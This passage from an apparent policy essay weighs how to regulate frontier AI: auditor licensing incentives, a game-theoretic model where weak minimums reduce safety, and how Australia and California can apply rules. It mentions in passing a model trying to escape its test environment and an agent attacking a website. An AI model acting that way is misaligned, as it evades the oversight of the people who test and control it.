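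Licensing can counteract this by giving assessors something to lose. Suppose an assessor examines ten models a year, and its licence is worth $30 million in future profits. Being lenient wins it two extra clients, worth $4 million, but in 20 per cent of its audits it passes a fault that a strict assessor would have caught. If the state rechecks each audit with a probability of 10 per cent and revokes the licence when it finds a missed fault, the assessor has about an 18 per cent chance of losing its licence. Its expected loss is $5.5 million, which is more than the $4 million it gains by being lenient.

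There may be too few frontier models for this to work. Suppose an assessor audits only two models a year, its licence is worth $6 million, and leniency wins it one of its clients, worth $2 million. The state would have to recheck more than nine audits in ten to deter leniency, and might as well do the audits itself. Revoking a licence is also harder when only two or three organisations know how to test a frontier model.

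The state could instead assign assessors by lot and pay them from a fund that all developers pay into. Assessors would then gain no clients by being lenient. But developers could no longer reward an assessor for being quick or technically better, which was one reason for having a market. That seems a small loss with only a handful of frontier developers. The independence standards in AB 1405 address a related problem, since an auditor that hopes to sell other services to a developer has a reason to please it even if the auditor was assigned by lot.

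### When a low minimum reduces safety

Even honest assessors enforce only the minimum the law sets, and a badly placed minimum can make AI less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models two kinds of developer. A general-purpose creator builds an AI model with many uses, and a domain specialist adapts it for one of them, such as medical screening. The two share the revenue.

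The regulator first announces a minimum safety level for the creator, the specialist or both. The two companies agree on how to split the revenue. The creator then decides how safe to make its model, and the specialist decides how much safety to add. If either company walks away, both get nothing.

In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, because customers pay more for a safer product. Let *a* be the level the creator reaches and *b* the final level. If they split the revenue equally, their profits are

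creator: *b*/2 − *a*²

specialist: *b*/2 − (*b* − *a*)²

Cost rises with the square of safety work, so doubling the work quadruples the cost. Without regulation, each company adds 0.25, because any more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The final safety level is 0.5, and each company earns about 0.19.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to reach 0.49, just below the product's current safety of 0.5. The creator can then skip safety work, because the specialist must reach 0.49 by itself or leave the market. Reaching 0.49 costs the specialist 0.240 and brings in 0.245, so it stays for a tiny profit. The creator also gets 0.245, which is more than it earned before, and final safety falls to 0.49.

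Without the legal minimum, the creator couldn't have done this profitably. If it had done no safety work, the specialist would have added only its usual 0.25, and the creator would have earned 0.125. The minimum guarantees that the specialist will do the work.

A minimum of 0.49 reduces safety by only 2 per cent, but lower minimums can reduce it by more. The table, calculated from the formulas above, shows other rules.

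| Minimum | Creator reaches | Final safety | Creator earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| **0.4 for the specialist** | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| **1 for the specialist** | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| **0.5 for the creator** | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| **0.5 for the creator, 1 for the specialist** | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the creator and the specialist split the revenue equally, any minimum for the specialist between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety. A lower minimum changes nothing, and a minimum of 0.5 or more can't reduce safety because the product would have to be at least as safe as before. If the creator receives a fifth of the revenue, the harmful range shrinks to between 0.45 and 0.5, since the creator has less to gain by leaving the work to the specialist. Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both companies receive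 part of the revenue, some low minimum for the specialist will reduce safety.

With the two minimums in the last row, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they did without regulation. They couldn't get this result by promising each other to do the extra work. Once the creator had reached 0.5, the specialist would earn 0.31 by stopping at 0.75 but only 0.25 by going on to 1. The creator can foresee this, so it has no reason to do its share. Laufer and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma and suggest that it may help explain why companies call for regulation. A less flattering explanation is that companies want to keep out competitors, though a company could have both motives.

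### Where a rule should fall

The backfiring result depends on the specialist being able to make up for safety work the creator leaves undone. This is plausible for a medical chatbot that gives careless advice, because the specialist can add its own checks, but much less so for a model that can explain how to make a pathogen or tries to escape from its test environment. If no specialist could reach the legal minimum from an unsafe starting point, none would use the model and the creator would earn nothing. The creator would then have to do the safety work itself, even though the law applied only to the specialists.

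Customers in the model also pay for safety, so both companies invest in it without regulation. If customers can't judge how safe a product is, as Askell and colleagues expected for AI, the companies may invest very little unless regulated. A modest minimum is then more likely to exceed that level and improve matters. The model assumes that everyone obeys the rules and that there is only one creator. If there were several, a specialist could switch to a safer one, which would make it harder for any creator to stop investing.

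These limits make the model a poor guide to the size of the effect, but it is still useful for deciding where to place a rule. In an example with one creator and three specialists, Laufer and colleagues found that a minimum for the specialists alone reduced safety in two of the three fields and in total. Adding a minimum for the creator avoided this. Legislators may be tempted to regulate only the hospital or employer that uses a model, because harm is easier to recognise there. The Californian and Australian proposals avoid this problem because both apply to frontier developers. Laufer and colleagues' model does not cover harm that a frontier model causes before any specialist receives it.

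The White House accord's signatories wrote that turning its four layers into law may make sense "over time". In this model, a minimum that applies only to the creator has no effect if the creator already exceeds it. If AI Central is right that every signatory already has the four layers, such a law would change little at those companies. It could still require something new of developers that didn't sign. Whether that would serve the law's purpose or be a barrier to competition depends on how dangerous those developers' models are.

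### Outsiders and the power of a market

Every legal minimum needs a threshold that determines which developers it covers. Piper Alderman lists computing power, capability and revenue among the options still open to Australia. Laufer and colleagues note that California's SB 1047, which did not become law, took account of how much a developer had invested. A revenue threshold exempts a start-up even if its model is among the most dangerous, while an investment threshold exempts one that has found a cheap way to build such a model. A capability threshold would fit the risk best, but somebody has to test a model before anyone knows whether the law covers it. Under any threshold, an exemption does little harm to careful developers as long as the exempt companies aren't serious competitors.

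The Australian duties would apply to every frontier developer that wants to operate in Australia, wherever it is based. If Australia provided 1 per cent of Anthropic's sales, that would be $470 million a year at the company's May 2026 rate, and Anthropic would spend $20 million on Australian reports and evaluations to keep those sales. But it would not delay every release worldwide if the delay cost 3 per cent of its total sales. It would instead release its models late in Australia or stop selling them there.

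A medium-sized country can therefore obtain documents, access for evaluators and prompt incident reports, but probably can't slow the race by itself. If six countries of that size adopted the same rule, a developer that stayed out of all six would lose 6 per cent of its sales, which is more than it would cost to obey the rule everywhere. A common evaluation framework, like the one the Paris signatories have promised, would make it easier for countries to apply this pressure together.

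A country can't use market access to influence a company that doesn't want to sell there. Conditions on market access also might not have prevented the intrusion that prompted the Australian plan, since an agent running in another country can attack an Australian website whether or not the model is sold in Australia. The review of that incident recommended considering changes to the criminal law for serious misconduct. Those changes could apply to companies that sell nothing in Australia, although Australia would need other countries' help to enforce them.

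California has more power over AI developers because several of the largest have their headquarters there. It can regulate how they train a model as well as how they sell it. A company could move its training to another state to avoid a cap on automated research, but moving its researchers would be slow and expensive. California could also still set conditions for selling to its residents.

The bigger threat to California's rules comes from the federal government. The Trump administration wants a national framework that overrides state AI laws, according to Mondaq's account of the FTC's proposed policy. Congress is also considering the FRONTIER Act, which Crowell & Moring says includes internal risk management and independent evaluation. A federal minimum would stop developers from avoiding a strict state's rules by moving to a lenient one. But if it replaced stricter state laws with little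 more than the White House accord's four layers, developers in California could have fewer obligations than before.
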